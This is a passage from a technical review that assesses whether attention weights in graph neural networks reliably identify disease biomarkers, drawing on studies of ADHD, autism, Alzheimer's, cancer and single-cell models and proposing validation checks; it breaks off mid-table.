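Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.624 gives a *d* of 0.45, and by a standard formula, a study would need about 159 people for an 80% chance of a significant result. With 76 people, the chance was about 49%. Ali offers this calculation only as a rough guide, and it is probably too optimistic, because choosing the best epoch inflated the 0.624. If the true AUC were 0.55, the study would need about 1,000 people by the same formula.

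The study therefore can't distinguish a weak signal from no signal. In either case, there is little reason to expect an explanation of this network to reveal the biology of ADHD, because even a ranking that perfectly reflected how the network uses each gene might only describe chance patterns in 76 blood samples. For the same reason, a low rank is not evidence that a gene is unrelated to ADHD.

### Three rankings of the same genes

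A network that predicts poorly still computes its output from something, so it remains possible to ask whether attention identifies the genes it used. Ali scored each gene in three ways:

- **Attention:** the average weight over all of the gene's edges and all participants in a fold, then over the folds that included the gene.
- **Permutation importance:** the fall in AUC when Ali shuffled the gene's expression values among the test participants, averaged over 20 shuffles.
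- **SHAP:** the gene's average effect on the output over many combinations of the other genes.

Each fold had its own set of 300 genes, and 475 genes received scores for attention, permutation importance and SHAP. Attention had a Spearman correlation of −0.35 with permutation importance and −0.22 with SHAP. Among the top 100 genes, these correlations were −0.57 and −0.41. None of the top 20 genes by attention were in the top 20 by either of the other methods.

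The lack of shared genes is not very striking, because two random lists of 20 from 475 genes share only 0.84 on average and share none about 42% of the time. The correlations over all 475 genes are better evidence. Those for the top 100 are harder to interpret, because restricting a comparison to highly ranked genes can itself create a negative correlation. If a researcher pools the genes in the top 100 of either list, a gene that ranks low on one list must rank high on the other to be included. Among these genes, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of about −0.58.

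### How much does the disagreement prove?

SHAP and permutation importance did not agree well with each other either. Their correlation was 0.27, and their top 20 lists shared two genes, SMARCA4 and SNORD12. Neither is a firm standard for judging attention.

Permutation importance is especially noisy here. A test fold of eight patients and seven controls has only 56 patient–control pairs, and reversing the order of one pair changes the AUC by 0.018. The network also averages each gene with 299 others before making its prediction. For most genes, the measured change in AUC may be little more than noise.

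SHAP measures how much a gene changes the network's output, whether or not the prediction becomes more accurate, while permutation importance measures how much the gene helps the network predict correctly. If a network has learned chance patterns, a gene can change the output a lot without making predictions more accurate. TMEM68 fits this description, with a high SHAP score but no positive permutation importance. SHAP is therefore the more relevant measure of whether the network relied on a gene, and it correlated less strongly with attention than permutation importance did.

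But noise would normally push a correlation towards zero, so it doesn't explain why these were negative, whereas the way Ali averaged the weights might. Averaging over edges tends to favour genes in sparsely connected parts of the graph, while changing a hub's expression alters the input to many other genes and so may affect the output more. Together, these tendencies could produce a negative correlation even if the attention weights were equal across each gene's neighbours. Ali's network also received the strength of each edge as an input, so the weights may also vary with edge strength in ways unrelated to the diagnosis. Comparing the ranking with one based on equal attention would show how much of the result comes from the averaging.

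Ali suggests that attention may have reflected a technical difference between samples, such as the total amount of RNA. Ali scored each participant's blood sample on marker genes for six cell types, and none of the scores differed significantly between people with ADHD and controls (p from 0.38 to 0.84). But several of the genes most consistently highlighted by attention rose and fell with the markers of several unrelated cell types at once. A difference in total RNA could cause this pattern, but a real change in one cell type should not.

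The suggestion is plausible, but it combines results based on two different attention scores. Ali examined cell markers for genes whose edges had the largest attention differences between patients and controls in at least three folds, whereas the negative correlations come from attention averaged over everyone. A more direct test would correlate the averaged score with how closely each gene follows the total RNA in a sample.

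### Ordinary tests, and a ranking that disappeared

Ali also looked for genes whose expression differed between the groups, without using a network. After correcting for multiple tests, Ali found no significant genes among all 76 people, among the 44 unrelated people, or within the twin pairs, even at a false discovery rate of 10%. The twin comparison controls for genetic background, age and sex, but 16 pairs is a small sample. Only two genes were among the 20 that differed most in both of the first two analyses, although the first analysis included all 44 people from the second.

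Tests on groups of related genes linked neither the attention ranking nor the permutation ranking to any biological pathway, even at a lenient threshold. They linked the SHAP ranking to three pathways, which concern DNA repair and the control of cell division.

An earlier version of Ali's analysis seemed much more successful, but it had data leakage and treated different RNA transcripts of the same gene as separate nodes. Five genes suggested by earlier research, including IFITM3 and RSAD2, appeared in the attention network in at least four of the five folds, and removing the candidate genes lowered the AUC. After Ali corrected these problems, only RSAD2 remained, in two folds and with a single connection. Removing it now raised the AUC.

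The corrections changed the list of genes much more than the overall AUC. The original candidates were no longer on the list, even though they had recurred across folds, passed a removal test and matched published research. Ali changed several things at once, so the comparison does not show which error had produced the original candidates.

Ali argues that a broken pipeline did not cause the null results, because two known groups of blood genes were still strongly co-expressed, with average correlations of 0.80 and 0.69. This is evidence that the expression data were processed correctly, but it does not show that any of the three rankings would have found a real disease signal. Ali could test this by adding an artificial difference to a few genes in the patients' data and checking which method ranked those genes highest.

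### High accuracy, but regions from another model

A more accurate network would make a better test of attention, but a high accuracy figure can be misleading too. Madani, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Anatomy*, examined two analyses of ABIDE, a public collection of brain scans from autistic people and controls at many sites. One used 400 people and the other 1,035:

| Analysis | Model | Accuracy |
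|---|---|---|
| 400 people | GCN, 116 brain regions | 73.3% |
| 400 people | GCN, 39 brain regions | 84.0% |
| 400 people | Five GATs combined | 95.0% |
| 1,035 people | BrainGAT | 58.3% |
| 1,035 people | Support vector machine | 69.4% |

The 95% accuracy comes from a single test set of 60 people, of whom the GATs classified 57 correctly. Madani and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 98%, which does not account for how the researchers selected the model. Feedback from the test set may have influenced which versions of the networks the researchers kept. The test participants came from the same scanning sites as the training participants, so the result does not show that the model would work at a new hospital.

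In the larger analysis, BrainGAT, which combines graph attention with a GCN, did worse than all three conventional models. Labeling every participant a control would have been correct 51.2% of the time. The models' accuracies in this analysis may be too high as well, because the correction for scanner differences used participants' diagnoses. The two analyses also differ in their brain regions, preprocessing and models, so the drop from 95% to 58% does not measure how one model's accuracy changes with more participants.

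The study also lists the regions that mattered most, led by the posterior cingulate cortex (14.2% of the total importance) and the precuneus (11.8%). Both belong to the default mode network, which earlier research had linked to autism. But the scores come from gradients in the GCN that was 73.3% accurate, so they are not attention weights and do not explain the combined GATs. Madani and colleagues state this clearly and do not call the regions biomarkers. A reader who saw the list beside the 95% could easily assume that both came from the same model.

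### Attention on tissue slides

Pathology offers a larger comparison. Researchers cut images of whole tissue slides into thousands of patches and train a network on them. The network gives each patch an attention weight, much as the hub does in Chanda and colleagues' retinal network. Researchers then colour the slide by these weights to look for new tissue biomarkers.

Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, tested attention and five other methods in 60 settings, combining ten datasets, three kinds of network and two ways of turning patches into features. They removed patches 1% at a time, first starting from the top of each ranking and then from the bottom. If a ranking is good, the prediction should fall quickly when the top patches are removed first and slowly when the bottom ones are. These networks accept any number of patches, so the researchers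 argue that removing some does not produce an unfamiliar input, whereas it can in a gene network.

They ranked the six methods and a random order from 1 (best) to 7 on every slide. The best method, which gave the network one patch at a time and recorded its prediction, averaged 1.8. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the prediction backwards through the network and divides it among the patches, averaged 2.1, and integrated gradients averaged 2.8. Attention and two simpler gradient methods averaged between 4.4 and 5.9. Attention was often close to random, though it was more competitive when the network classified slides than when it predicted a quantity or survival.

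One reason is probably that attention weights don't show whether a patch raises or lowers the prediction. A patch that strongly suggests low activity of a gene may get a high weight, but removing it will raise the predicted activity, which counts against attention in the test. A biomarker ranking needs this information too, to distinguish tissue patterns that indicate disease from those that indicate health.

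Experiments with artificial data support this explanation. *CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) tested networks on sets of handwritten digits where the images that supported or contradicted the correct answer were known. On one task, standard attention found the supporting images as well as the paper's own method did, and both scored 86.8 out of 100. When the scores for supporting and contradicting images were averaged, standard attention fell to 53.1, while the paper's method reached 89.7.

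Chraki and colleagues' method trains a second set of attention weights that must stay close to the first but lead to a different prediction. The second set highlights the contradicting images, whereas with standard attention they had to treat low weights as contradiction. On a second task, their method was also better at finding supporting images (85.7 against 76.9), so failing to separate supporting from contradicting images is not standard attention's only problem.

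Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues also compared the rankings with a biological measurement. They trained networks to predict the total activity of a gene in a region of breast cancer tissue, then checked whether the patches ranked as important were where the gene was active. For the gene FASN, the three best methods had correlations of 0.54 to 0.78 with the measured activity on three of four slides. Attention's correlations were consistently lower for both FASN and a second gene, ERBB2. Four slides are too few for firm conclusions, but this check is more independent than comparing a ranking with published papers, because the networks were not trained on measurements for individual patches.

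These networks work on sets of patches instead of biological graphs. In a cell graph, each node is a cell nucleus and the edges join nearby nuclei. *Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology*, by Jaume, Pati and colleagues, compared four explanation methods on cell graphs of breast tissue, with about 1,500 nuclei per graph on average. GNNExplainer's explanations best matched the differences in size and shape that pathologists expect between benign and malignant nuclei. Attention was not among the four methods, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would do on cell graphs.

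### Attention between genes in single cells

Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on gene expression from millions of single cells. Genes in these models can attend to one another much as words do in a language model, and some researchers interpret high attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested this interpretation using data from experiments that had reduced the activity of one gene at a time and measured which other genes changed.

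In 280 such experiments on a leukaemia cell line, attention in Geneformer predicted which genes would change (AUC 0.704) about as well as the ordinary correlation between each gene's expression and that of the altered gene (0.703). Ranking genes by how much their expression varies between cells did much better (0.881), even though it used no information about which gene the experiment had altered. Some genes change easily whatever the experiment, so a score can do fairly well just by ranking those genes highly.

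Kendiukhov then tested whether attention adds anything to such simple measures. A model that used each gene's average expression, its variance and how often it went undetected had an AUC of 0.895. Adding attention lowered the AUC by 0.0004, and the sample was large enough to detect a change of 0.005.

Attention did better in a line of cells from the retina, where it predicted the changes with an AUC of 0.748, against 0.658 for correlation, over more than 1,000 experiments. But the simple measures alone reached 0.942, and adding attention raised this by only 0.0001. Attention beat correlation in these cells because it tracked each gene's general properties more closely. In a third set of experiments, which increased genes' activity instead of reducing it, attention did worse than correlation (0.55 against 0.65).

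Kendiukhov also switched off the attention heads that best matched known gene regulation. Switching off the top 50 of 324 had no significant effect, whereas switching off 20 random heads lowered the AUC from 0.704 to 0.697. The apparent unimportance of the "regulatory" heads may be partly an artefact of the test. The baseline of 0.704 is the score for attention in layer 13. If the test kept using that layer, switching off heads in later layers could not have changed the result, which would explain why removing every head in layer 14 left the AUC exactly the same. The heads that best match known regulation also tend to be in late layers. The comparison with simple measures does not have this problem, so it is the stronger evidence.

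The same comparison would also be appropriate for a GAT trained on patient data. If ranking genes by variance or average expression predicts the outcome of a laboratory experiment as well as ranking them by attention, the attention weights have not improved the choice of genes.

### Results that favour attention

The near-infrared study of Alzheimer's disease gives the best result so far for attention on patients' graphs. Deleting the most-attended connections hurt the network's performance far more than deleting random ones (p below 0.01). Unlike Ali's network, this one seemed to predict well, with a macro-F1 of 0.846. That figure is probably too high, because the network and its inputs were chosen by their cross-validation results. *Interpretable Network-Level Biomarker Discovery for Alzheimer’s Stage Assessment* compared combinations of three kinds of network, eight sets of features, two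 ways of drawing the edges and three versions of the signal.

In *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning*, a transformer predicted sepsis from intensive-care records. Attention and SHAP both gave high importance to heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen and lactate, all of which doctors associate with sepsis. The two methods matched less closely on glucose, white blood cells, breathing rate and temperature. Attention was sometimes higher for vital signs that staff record often, while SHAP gave more importance to laboratory results. A ranking by attention may therefore partly reflect how often a hospital measures something.

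*3DICE* (Liu, Le and Chua, 2026) used attention between a drug's atoms and a protein's amino acids to predict whether the two interact. It reports that attention consistently highlighted the parts that mattered to the decision but was not specific to either outcome, interaction or no interaction. Attention had the same weakness on the tissue slides.

The Alzheimer's and ADHD results do not directly contradict each other. The Alzheimer's test scored connections and compared them only with random deletions. In the ADHD test, Ali converted the attention weights into gene scores and compared those with other attribution methods, using a network that did no better than chance. Running both tests on one network that clearly predicts a disease in new patients would show whether the ADHD failure came from the conversion to gene scores, the weak network or attention itself.

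## Does agreement with known biology validate an attention ranking?

Many researchers who publish a ranking look up its top genes or brain regions in earlier papers, or check whether the genes share biological pathways. Both checks measure plausibility. A ranking can pass them because of how the graph was built, or because some genes have been studied more than others.

### Why researchers compare rankings with earlier work

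A ranking with no link to anything known about the disease would be suspicious. If a ranking for prostate cancer left out AR, the gene for the receptor that hormone treatments target, the omission would more likely be a mistake in the analysis than a discovery. Prior knowledge also helps a laboratory decide which of 20 candidates to test first.

Checking a ranking against known biology can also expose bad explanations. In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) trained a graph network without attention to tell breast tumours from normal tissue, then applied several attribution methods to it. Integrated gradients favoured genes that make proteins, plain gradients favoured genes for signalling between nerve cells, and layer-wise relevance propagation favoured genes that break down foreign chemicals.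 Someone who knows breast cancer would doubt all three lists, though they describe the same trained network.

Higgins and colleagues then combined the methods and found that the combined ranking pointed to pathways more typical of cancer, which they treat as a reason to prefer it. But once researchers choose a method because its results match known biology, that match is no longer independent evidence that the method works.

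Pathway checks also depend on what the list is compared with. Suppose a network contains 300 genes active in blood, of which 60 are immune genes. A random top 20 would include four immune genes on average. If immune genes make up 5% of the whole genome, a test against the genome would expect only one, and the random list would seem to have four times too many. The right comparison is with the genes that could have made the list. (All these numbers are invented.)

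### What recurred across 65 brain studies

Chan and colleagues found that only 6 of the 65 studies they reviewed used objective measures to test whether their reported features were robust. The usual practice was to report the top few features and cite earlier papers with similar findings. The features varied greatly between studies of the same disorder, and only a few regions recurred:

| Disorder | Studies | Regions reported by several studies |
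|---|---|---|
| Autism | 42 | Precuneus, superior temporal gyrus, thalamus, prefrontal cortex, cingulate cortex |
| Depression | 20 | Pallidum, lingual gyrus, precentral gyrus, superior frontal gyrus, thalamus |
| Schizophrenia | 11 | Medial superior frontal gyrus, lingual gyrus, calcarine fissure, anterior cingulate, middle frontal gyrus |
| ADHD | 4 | Middle frontal gyrus |

Some studies covered more than one disorder. Connections were much less consistent between studies. No connection matched exactly across the autism studies, and none appeared in more than one depression study.

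Even the recurring regions are weaker evidence than they seem, because some regions would recur by chance. The review's tables list regions for 25 of the 42 autism analyses, and the precuneus appears in seven of those lists, two of which come from one paper. The most popular atlas has roughly 58 regions if left and right count as one. If each list named five of these at random, a given region would appear in about two of the 25 lists, but the most frequent region would typically appear in five or six.

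The studies also share participants. Of the 42 autism analyses, 37 used ABIDE or its successor, and 16 of the 20 depression studies used the same Chinese collection of scans. When two studies of the same data agree, they may have found the same quirk in the same people. The schizophrenia results are more encouraging because some regions recurred across datasets from different countries.

The choice of attribution method also matters. Two of the schizophrenia papers analysed the same 184-person dataset with different methods and highlighted no connections in common. One highlighted connections of the left hippocampus, and the other highlighted those of the left insula and the underside of the frontal lobe.

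One attention-based study applied the same model to two depression datasets and found several of the same connections in both. Many of these join matching regions on the left and right sides of the brain, such as the two caudate nuclei, and such pairs tend to be strongly correlated in healthy people too. Another shared connection, between neighbouring parts of the left inferior frontal gyrus, also appeared on the study's list for autism. Depression and autism may share some biology, but a model that ranks strong connections highly in any brain would produce the same overlap.

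### An Alzheimer's ranking compared with simpler ones

Few studies check whether a ranking that ignores attention would match known biology equally well. Teji, Bandyopadhyay and Roy (2026) made this comparison in *Graph Attention Based Prioritization of Disease Responsible Genes from Multimodal Alzheimer's Network*. Their method, NETRA, uses a graph transformer in which each gene attends to its neighbours in a network of 11,229 genes. A gene's score is the total attention it receives across all heads and layers.

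They tested the ranking with gene set enrichment analysis. The method goes down the list from the top, raising a running total at each gene in a chosen pathway and lowering it at every other gene. The total peaks high if the pathway's genes cluster near the top. Dividing the peak by its typical value for random gene sets gives the normalised enrichment score.

NETRA scored about 3.9 for the Alzheimer's pathway in KEGG, a database of biological pathways. Teji and colleagues ranked the same genes by four measures of each gene's centrality in the network. PageRank, which measures how often a random walk visits a gene, scored 2.36. Degree scored 2.08, eigenvector centrality (which favours genes with well-connected neighbours) 1.95, and betweenness (which counts the shortest paths through a gene) 1.4. Although PageRank scored lower than NETRA, its result was slightly more statistically significant.

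The comparison makes it unlikely that NETRA merely reproduces a ranking by degree. It doesn't show that learned attention explains the difference, because NETRA also used gene expression data and other inputs that the four measures lack. Testing that would require a baseline missing from the comparison, NETRA's own score with equal attention, which isn't the same as degree or PageRank.

The test may also be partly circular, measuring information that was already in the network. The network included protein interactions from STRING and similarities between genes in Gene Ontology, a catalogue of gene functions, and KEGG draws on much of the same published research.

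Teji and colleagues trained the model to predict which genes share an edge in the network. Some of the expression data came from research on Alzheimer's disease, but the model did not learn to tell patients from healthy people. A high score therefore means that the model puts a lot of attention on that gene when it processes other genes to reconstruct the network.

The enriched pathways are not specific to Alzheimer's disease either. The pathway for the ribosome, which makes proteins in every cell, was more statistically significant than the Alzheimer's pathway, and the pathways for Parkinson's disease, COVID-19 and several cancers were also significant. Teji and colleagues attribute the overlap between the brain diseases to shared genes, particularly those for tubulin, a protein that forms part of the cell's skeleton. They interpret the overlap as a mechanism common to neurodegenerative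 diseases, but it could also mean that the ranking favours highly active genes that every cell needs.

Their most independent evidence is that four of the top 40 genes lie in a region of chromosome 12 that earlier studies had linked to late-onset Alzheimer's disease. However, three of the tubulin genes behind the pathway results, TUBA1A, TUBA1B and TUBA1C, are next to each other in that region. If they are among the four, the genetic and pathway results largely repeat each other.

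### Why well-studied genes look important

Researchers test some proteins far more often than others, and each test adds to a protein's recorded interactions. Blumenthal, Lucchetta and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of power law distributions in protein-protein interaction networks through study bias*, combined 41,862 studies into a network of 17,865 human proteins. A protein's degree correlated at 0.57 with how often researchers had used it as bait, meaning the protein whose partners an experiment looks for.

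Hubs can appear even where no interactions exist. Blumenthal and colleagues simulated experiments on proteins that never interact, with a false positive in one of every 1,700 tests. They used each protein as bait as often as real researchers had. The resulting network of false positives had the same kind of degree distribution as real protein interaction networks, with a few hubs and many proteins with few connections.

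They then checked the 50 largest hubs in the real network against lists of disease genes. The hubs were enriched for many diseases, especially cancer. So a list made without any patient data can pass the test that studies use to validate their rankings.

Blumenthal and colleagues corrected for uneven testing in three ways. They found no significant enrichment for any disease when they divided each protein's degree by the number of times it had served as bait, or when they used only data from a single project that had tested proteins systematically. When they counted only interactions in which the protein was not the bait, a weaker enrichment remained for nervous system disorders, apparently because of proteins that help others fold. The three corrections produce different sets of hubs, so nobody can yet say how much of a protein's degree reflects real interactions rather than uneven testing.

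The pathway databases have the same bias. *CommWalker*, a method for evaluating groups of proteins, is based on the observation that well-studied proteins have both more recorded interactions and more recorded functions. A ranking that favours hubs will therefore favour genes that belong to many pathways and appear in many papers. A search for those genes will usually find some link to the disease being studied, whichever disease it is.

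Favouring hubs also means missing less connected genes. *DADA* (2011) showed that two standard methods for ranking disease genes in a network did well on highly connected proteins but poorly on those with fewer than six interactions, which include the products of many known disease genes.

### Hubs and terminal nodes in breast cancer

Higgins and colleagues examined attribution scores around the well-known breast cancer genes TP53, BRCA1, ESR1 and MYC. With integrated gradients, the average score was zero at the gene itself, highest among its direct neighbours, and lower with each further step. For ESR1, it was 0.093 one step away, 0.017 two steps away and 0.0008 three steps away. They call this pattern the eye of the storm and use it to search for other disease-related hubs.

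The zero at the centre may have a simpler cause. Integrated gradients multiplies each gene's score by the difference between its input and a baseline, which is usually zero. A gene whose missing expression value was filled in as zero would therefore score exactly zero, however much the network depended on it. Plain gradients skip this multiplication, and they gave ESR1 and TP53 high scores. This explanation is an inference, but checking the four input values would settle it.

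The high average next to the hubs also depends on a few genes with very high scores. With integrated gradients, the AUC for separating a hub's neighbourhood from all other genes was between 0.26 and 0.29, well below chance, so most genes in the neighbourhood ranked below most genes outside it.

Higgins and colleagues look for new hubs by dividing the average attribution one and two steps from a gene by the average at three or more steps. Because the method outputs a ranking, its rank correlation with degree is more relevant than the share of variance that degree explains. The rank correlation was 0.79 for the best combined version of the score, higher than the 0.72 for integrated gradients alone. They report that degree explains only 2.3% of the variance in their combined version, down from 19.6% with integrated gradients alone, but the 2.3% comes from fitting a straight line to scores that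 include a few enormous values.

Their correction has the same problem. They subtracted the part of each score that the straight line predicted, and TP53 stayed in fifth place, but the line predicted so little that subtracting it could hardly have changed the order at the top. Higgins and colleagues themselves call for degree-matched controls and independent biological validation before anyone draws conclusions about mechanisms.

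A 2025 master's thesis reached a seemingly opposite result with attention weights. It used GATs to classify breast cancer subtypes, and 98 of the 99 genes it selected were terminal nodes, at the edge of the network. They were consistently connected to established cancer genes such as TP53 and ESR1.

The scoring rule could produce this pattern by itself. Each gene's attention weights over its neighbours sum to 1, so a gene with one neighbour typically places far more weight on it than a hub places on each of its many neighbours. If a study ranks edges by attention and lists the genes at both ends, or averages the weights on a gene's edges in both directions, terminal genes will tend to rank high. A rule that counts only the attention a gene receives would tend to rank them low, because a terminal gene attached to a hub receives very little. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and applying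 the same rule with each gene's attention split equally among its neighbours would test it.

The link to TP53 is also weaker evidence than it seems. In the version of STRING that Higgins and colleagues used, TP53 and its direct neighbours made up about 2,056 of roughly 19,000 genes, so a random list of 20 genes would include about two of them on average. A gene's only neighbour is also likely to be a hub such as TP53, because hubs have so many of the edges.

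### Confounding by site, movement and scan length

A confounder is something other than the disease that differs between patients and controls and also affects the measurements. Suppose one hospital scanned 80 patients and 20 controls, and another scanned 20 patients and 80 controls. A network that could only tell the two scanners apart would still classify 80% of people correctly. Like the Y-chromosome genes that Ali removed, the regions it used to identify the scanner could rank high without being markers of the disease.

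Brekin, Moldavskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Supervised Pairwise Graph Representations*, found an extreme case in brain scans from the Human Connectome Project. Recording length alone predicted, with an AUC of 0.941, whether a person was looking at fearful or neutral images. When they cropped all the recordings to the same length, the AUC fell to 0.5. They excluded a language task because the number of blocks in the recording separated its two conditions perfectly even after cropping.

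Attention can follow a confounder in a similar way. In a separate experiment, Brekin and colleagues trained a small transformer to reverse sequences and built graphs from its internal representations. Node centrality in these graphs correlated with how specialised the attention heads were, with correlations of up to 0.935, but the relationship disappeared among sequences of equal length. Attention can spread over more items in a longer sequence, and centrality happened to fall with length, so centrality and specialisation changed together without any direct link.

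Something similar could happen in a GAT that uses scans from two hospitals. Suppose one hospital's scanner is noisier, so that a typical region there has 10 correlations above the threshold instead of 20. An equal share of attention is then 0.10 at that hospital and 0.05 at the other. If the noisier hospital scanned most of the patients, many connections will appear to receive more attention in people with the disease.

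Movement in the scanner also changes the correlations between regions, and children with ADHD or autism may move more than others. Differences in the quality of blood samples can have a similar effect. Ali suspected this when high-attention genes rose and fell with markers of several unrelated cell types.

Chan and colleagues found that most of the studies they reviewed did not account for age and sex. They also cite earlier work in which features from pooled scans tended to reflect the largest site, and correcting for site changed the list. Agreement with earlier papers does not reveal such problems if the earlier papers had the same confounders. A better check is to compare patients with controls from the same site who are similar in age, sex and movement, and see whether the ranking holds. Researchers can also train the same network to predict the site or the amount of movement using only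 controls. If the same regions rank highest, the original list may have little to do with the disease.

### Comparisons that known biology has to beat

Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, measured how much of a ranking comes from the network's structure. They used P-NET, which has no graph attention. Its layers represent genes and pathways, connected according to a database, and it predicts from mutations whether a prostate cancer has spread. They trained it repeatedly on the real data from 1,013 patients and on the same data with shuffled outcomes, then subtracted the scores obtained with shuffled outcomes from those obtained with the real ones.

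AR's score stayed high, but TP53's fell below zero, so TP53 had ranked high because of its position in the network. TP53 may still play a part in prostate cancer, but the model would have highlighted it either way. P-NET already adjusted its scores for degree, but nodes on many of the shortest paths between other nodes still tended to score higher.

Esser-Skala and Fortelny also trained P-NET on lung, breast, bowel and prostate cancer. Correlations between the raw scores for different cancers ranged from 0.55 to 0.83. After the subtraction, they ranged from −0.02 to 0.47. Much of the apparent similarity between the four cancers probably came from the shared network rather than from common biology. The overlap between psychiatric disorders in Chan and colleagues' review could have a similar origin, though nobody has tested it this way.

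#### Rewired networks

Another control keeps the patients' data but scrambles the graph by repeatedly picking two edges, A–B and C–D, and replacing them with A–D and C–B. Every gene keeps its degree but loses its real partners. If a GAT trained on the scrambled graph ranks known disease genes just as highly, the specific interactions did not contribute to the match. Gene expression might still have contributed, since rewiring doesn't change it.

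Blumenthal and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which methods for finding disease-related groups of genes did as well on rewired networks as on real ones. Kersting, Bucheron and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring and evaluating network medicine-based disease modules with nextflow*, include rewiring in software that runs six such methods, each of which starts from known disease genes and adds others. They found another form of circularity, in which three of the methods gave clearly different results for different diseases mainly because the results still contained the starting genes. Only one method still distinguished the diseases well by the genes it added. The results also depended on the network, since running the same method with the same starting genes on a different network gave a median overlap below 0.5.

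#### Random lists with the same degrees

Researchers can also compare the top genes with random genes that have equally many neighbours. *Peroxisomal interactome mapping enables network-based modelling of function and disease* used 1,000 such sets to test whether disease-related proteins from one compartment of the cell form an unusually large connected group. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random sets that equal or exceed the real result}}{1 + \text{number of random sets}}$$

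Suppose 14 of the top 20 genes in an attention ranking appear in earlier papers on the disease. If random lists of 20 genes average 5, with a standard deviation of 2, the result looks overwhelming, at 4.5 standard deviations above chance. If random lists matched on degree average 12, with the same standard deviation, it is only one standard deviation above. Matching on the number of papers about each gene would be even stricter, because two genes with the same degree can appear in very different numbers of papers.

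#### Random gene signatures

A gene list may also gain support if a simple classifier that uses only those genes predicts the disease. The breast cancer thesis reduced its results to a panel of 70 genes, which classified subtypes with 75.3% accuracy from expression alone. Such a panel is more useful than a literature search because another laboratory could measure it. But breast cancer subtypes differ in the expression of so many genes that a random panel of 70 might also do well. A fair test would train the same classifier on many random panels with similar average expression and variance, and report how many match the chosen panel's accuracy.

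#### Evidence that doesn't come from earlier papers

Genome-wide association studies compare DNA variants across the whole genome, so they test genes regardless of earlier interest in them. *Assessment of network module identification across complex diseases* (2019) used 180 of these studies to judge 75 methods for finding groups of related genes in networks. Researchers could test an attention ranking in the same way, as long as they did not use genetic results to build the graph or count neighbouring genes as separate successes. A ranking that fails this test could still contain a useful diagnostic marker, because a disease can change the expression of genes whose variants do not affect the risk of getting it.

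## Which checks should come before an attention ranking is called a biomarker?

Agreement with earlier papers is weak evidence, so an attention ranking needs to pass other checks before a laboratory builds a test around it. The table lists eight checks in the order they should be done, since failing one should stop the work. For example, if a network cannot detect the disease, the stability of its ranking hardly matters.

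| | Check | What counts as a pass | What a pass allows researchers to claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Performance without leakage | The network beats the same pipeline trained on shuffled diagnoses | The data contain something related to the diagnosis |
| 2 | Simpler models | The network beats a version with uniform attention, a GCN and a conventional model | Learned attention improves the prediction |
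| 3 | Intervention on the inputs | Changing the values of high-ranked genes alters the output more than changing those of low-ranked genes | The network relies on the high-ranked genes |
| 4 | Randomisation | Shuffling the diagnoses or randomising the parameters changes the ranking more than a new seed does | The ranking depends on what the network learned |
| 5 | Stability | Lists from new seeds, new splits and slightly different graphs overlap well above chance | Repeating the analysis on similar data would give a similar list |
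| 6 | Other explanations | The ranking holds after accounting for degree, variance and confounders such as site, age and sex | None of these factors explains the ranking |
| 7 | Independent statistics | A test that does not use the network finds a difference, after correction for every gene tested | The gene or panel differs between the groups in this sample |
| 8 | Outside cohort | A list frozen in advance shows the same differences in people recruited elsewhere | The association holds beyond the original study |

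The shuffled runs in the first check must repeat every step of the real analysis, including choosing the genes, building the graph and deciding when to stop training. The ADHD study's shuffled runs scored well above 0.5, which shows why this is necessary. Researchers should also preserve known confounders when they shuffle. In the earlier example of two hospitals, one had mostly patients and the other mostly controls. If researchers shuffle the diagnoses only within each hospital, a network that merely recognises the scanner will still be 80% accurate, so the real network has to beat 80% rather than 50%. In a twin study, researchers can do the same by swapping the diagnoses at random within pairs.

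A study can continue after failing the second check. If uniform attention predicts as well as learned attention, the disease signal may still be real, but researchers have little reason to look for it in the attention weights. They could instead rank the genes by permutation importance or by a simpler model's coefficients.

The seventh check must correct for every gene that could have made the list. A p-value of 0.001 for one of 300 genes becomes 0.3 after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies it by the number of tests. Correcting only for the top 20 would give 0.02, but that is misleading if researchers used data from the same participants to choose those 20. In an outside cohort, correcting for 20 is legitimate because researchers chose the genes beforehand. Genes that matter only in combination may fail individually, so researchers can instead test one score for the whole panel if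 they fix its formula first.

### Shuffling the labels

The randomisation check comes from image recognition. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that matter to a network. In one test, the researchers trained a second network on the same training images with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise the shuffled labels, but it does no better than guessing on new images. The researchers then applied each method to both networks, using the same test images, and compared the explanations by eye and by Spearman correlation. If a method gives much the same explanation for both networks, the explanation shows little of what the first network learned from the real labels.

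Some popular methods did badly. Guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method, still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant when the network had been trained on shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues also warned that an analyst could mistake the maps from integrated gradients for legitimate explanations. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), plain gradients pass the test, but methods that multiply the gradient by the input tend to show the shape of the digit whatever labels the network was trained on. A blank pixel has a value of zero, so multiplying by it gives a score of zero. With gene expression, the same multiplication would favour genes with large input values.

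The textbook also notes that the label test conflicts with completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the change in output between a baseline and the real input. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness partly because it multiplies by the input. A network trained on shuffled labels also computes its output from the pixels, so a map showing the digit might describe that network correctly. A faithful ranking can therefore fail the label test. The failure still matters in a biomarker study, because a ranking that would look the same without the real diagnoses gives no information about the disease.

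When each gene starts with one expression value, a first-layer head in an original GAT can only rank a gene's neighbours by expression, in ascending or descending order. Within that neighbourhood, the rankings from a real and a shuffled run therefore have a correlation of exactly 1 or −1. If the two directions are equally common among the shuffled runs, the average correlation is 0, so attention can appear to pass the check when it has failed. Researchers should examine the individual runs as well as the average.

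They also need to know how much the ranking changes between seeds. These invented averages show why:

| Correlation between two real runs | Correlation between a real and a shuffled run | Likely reading |
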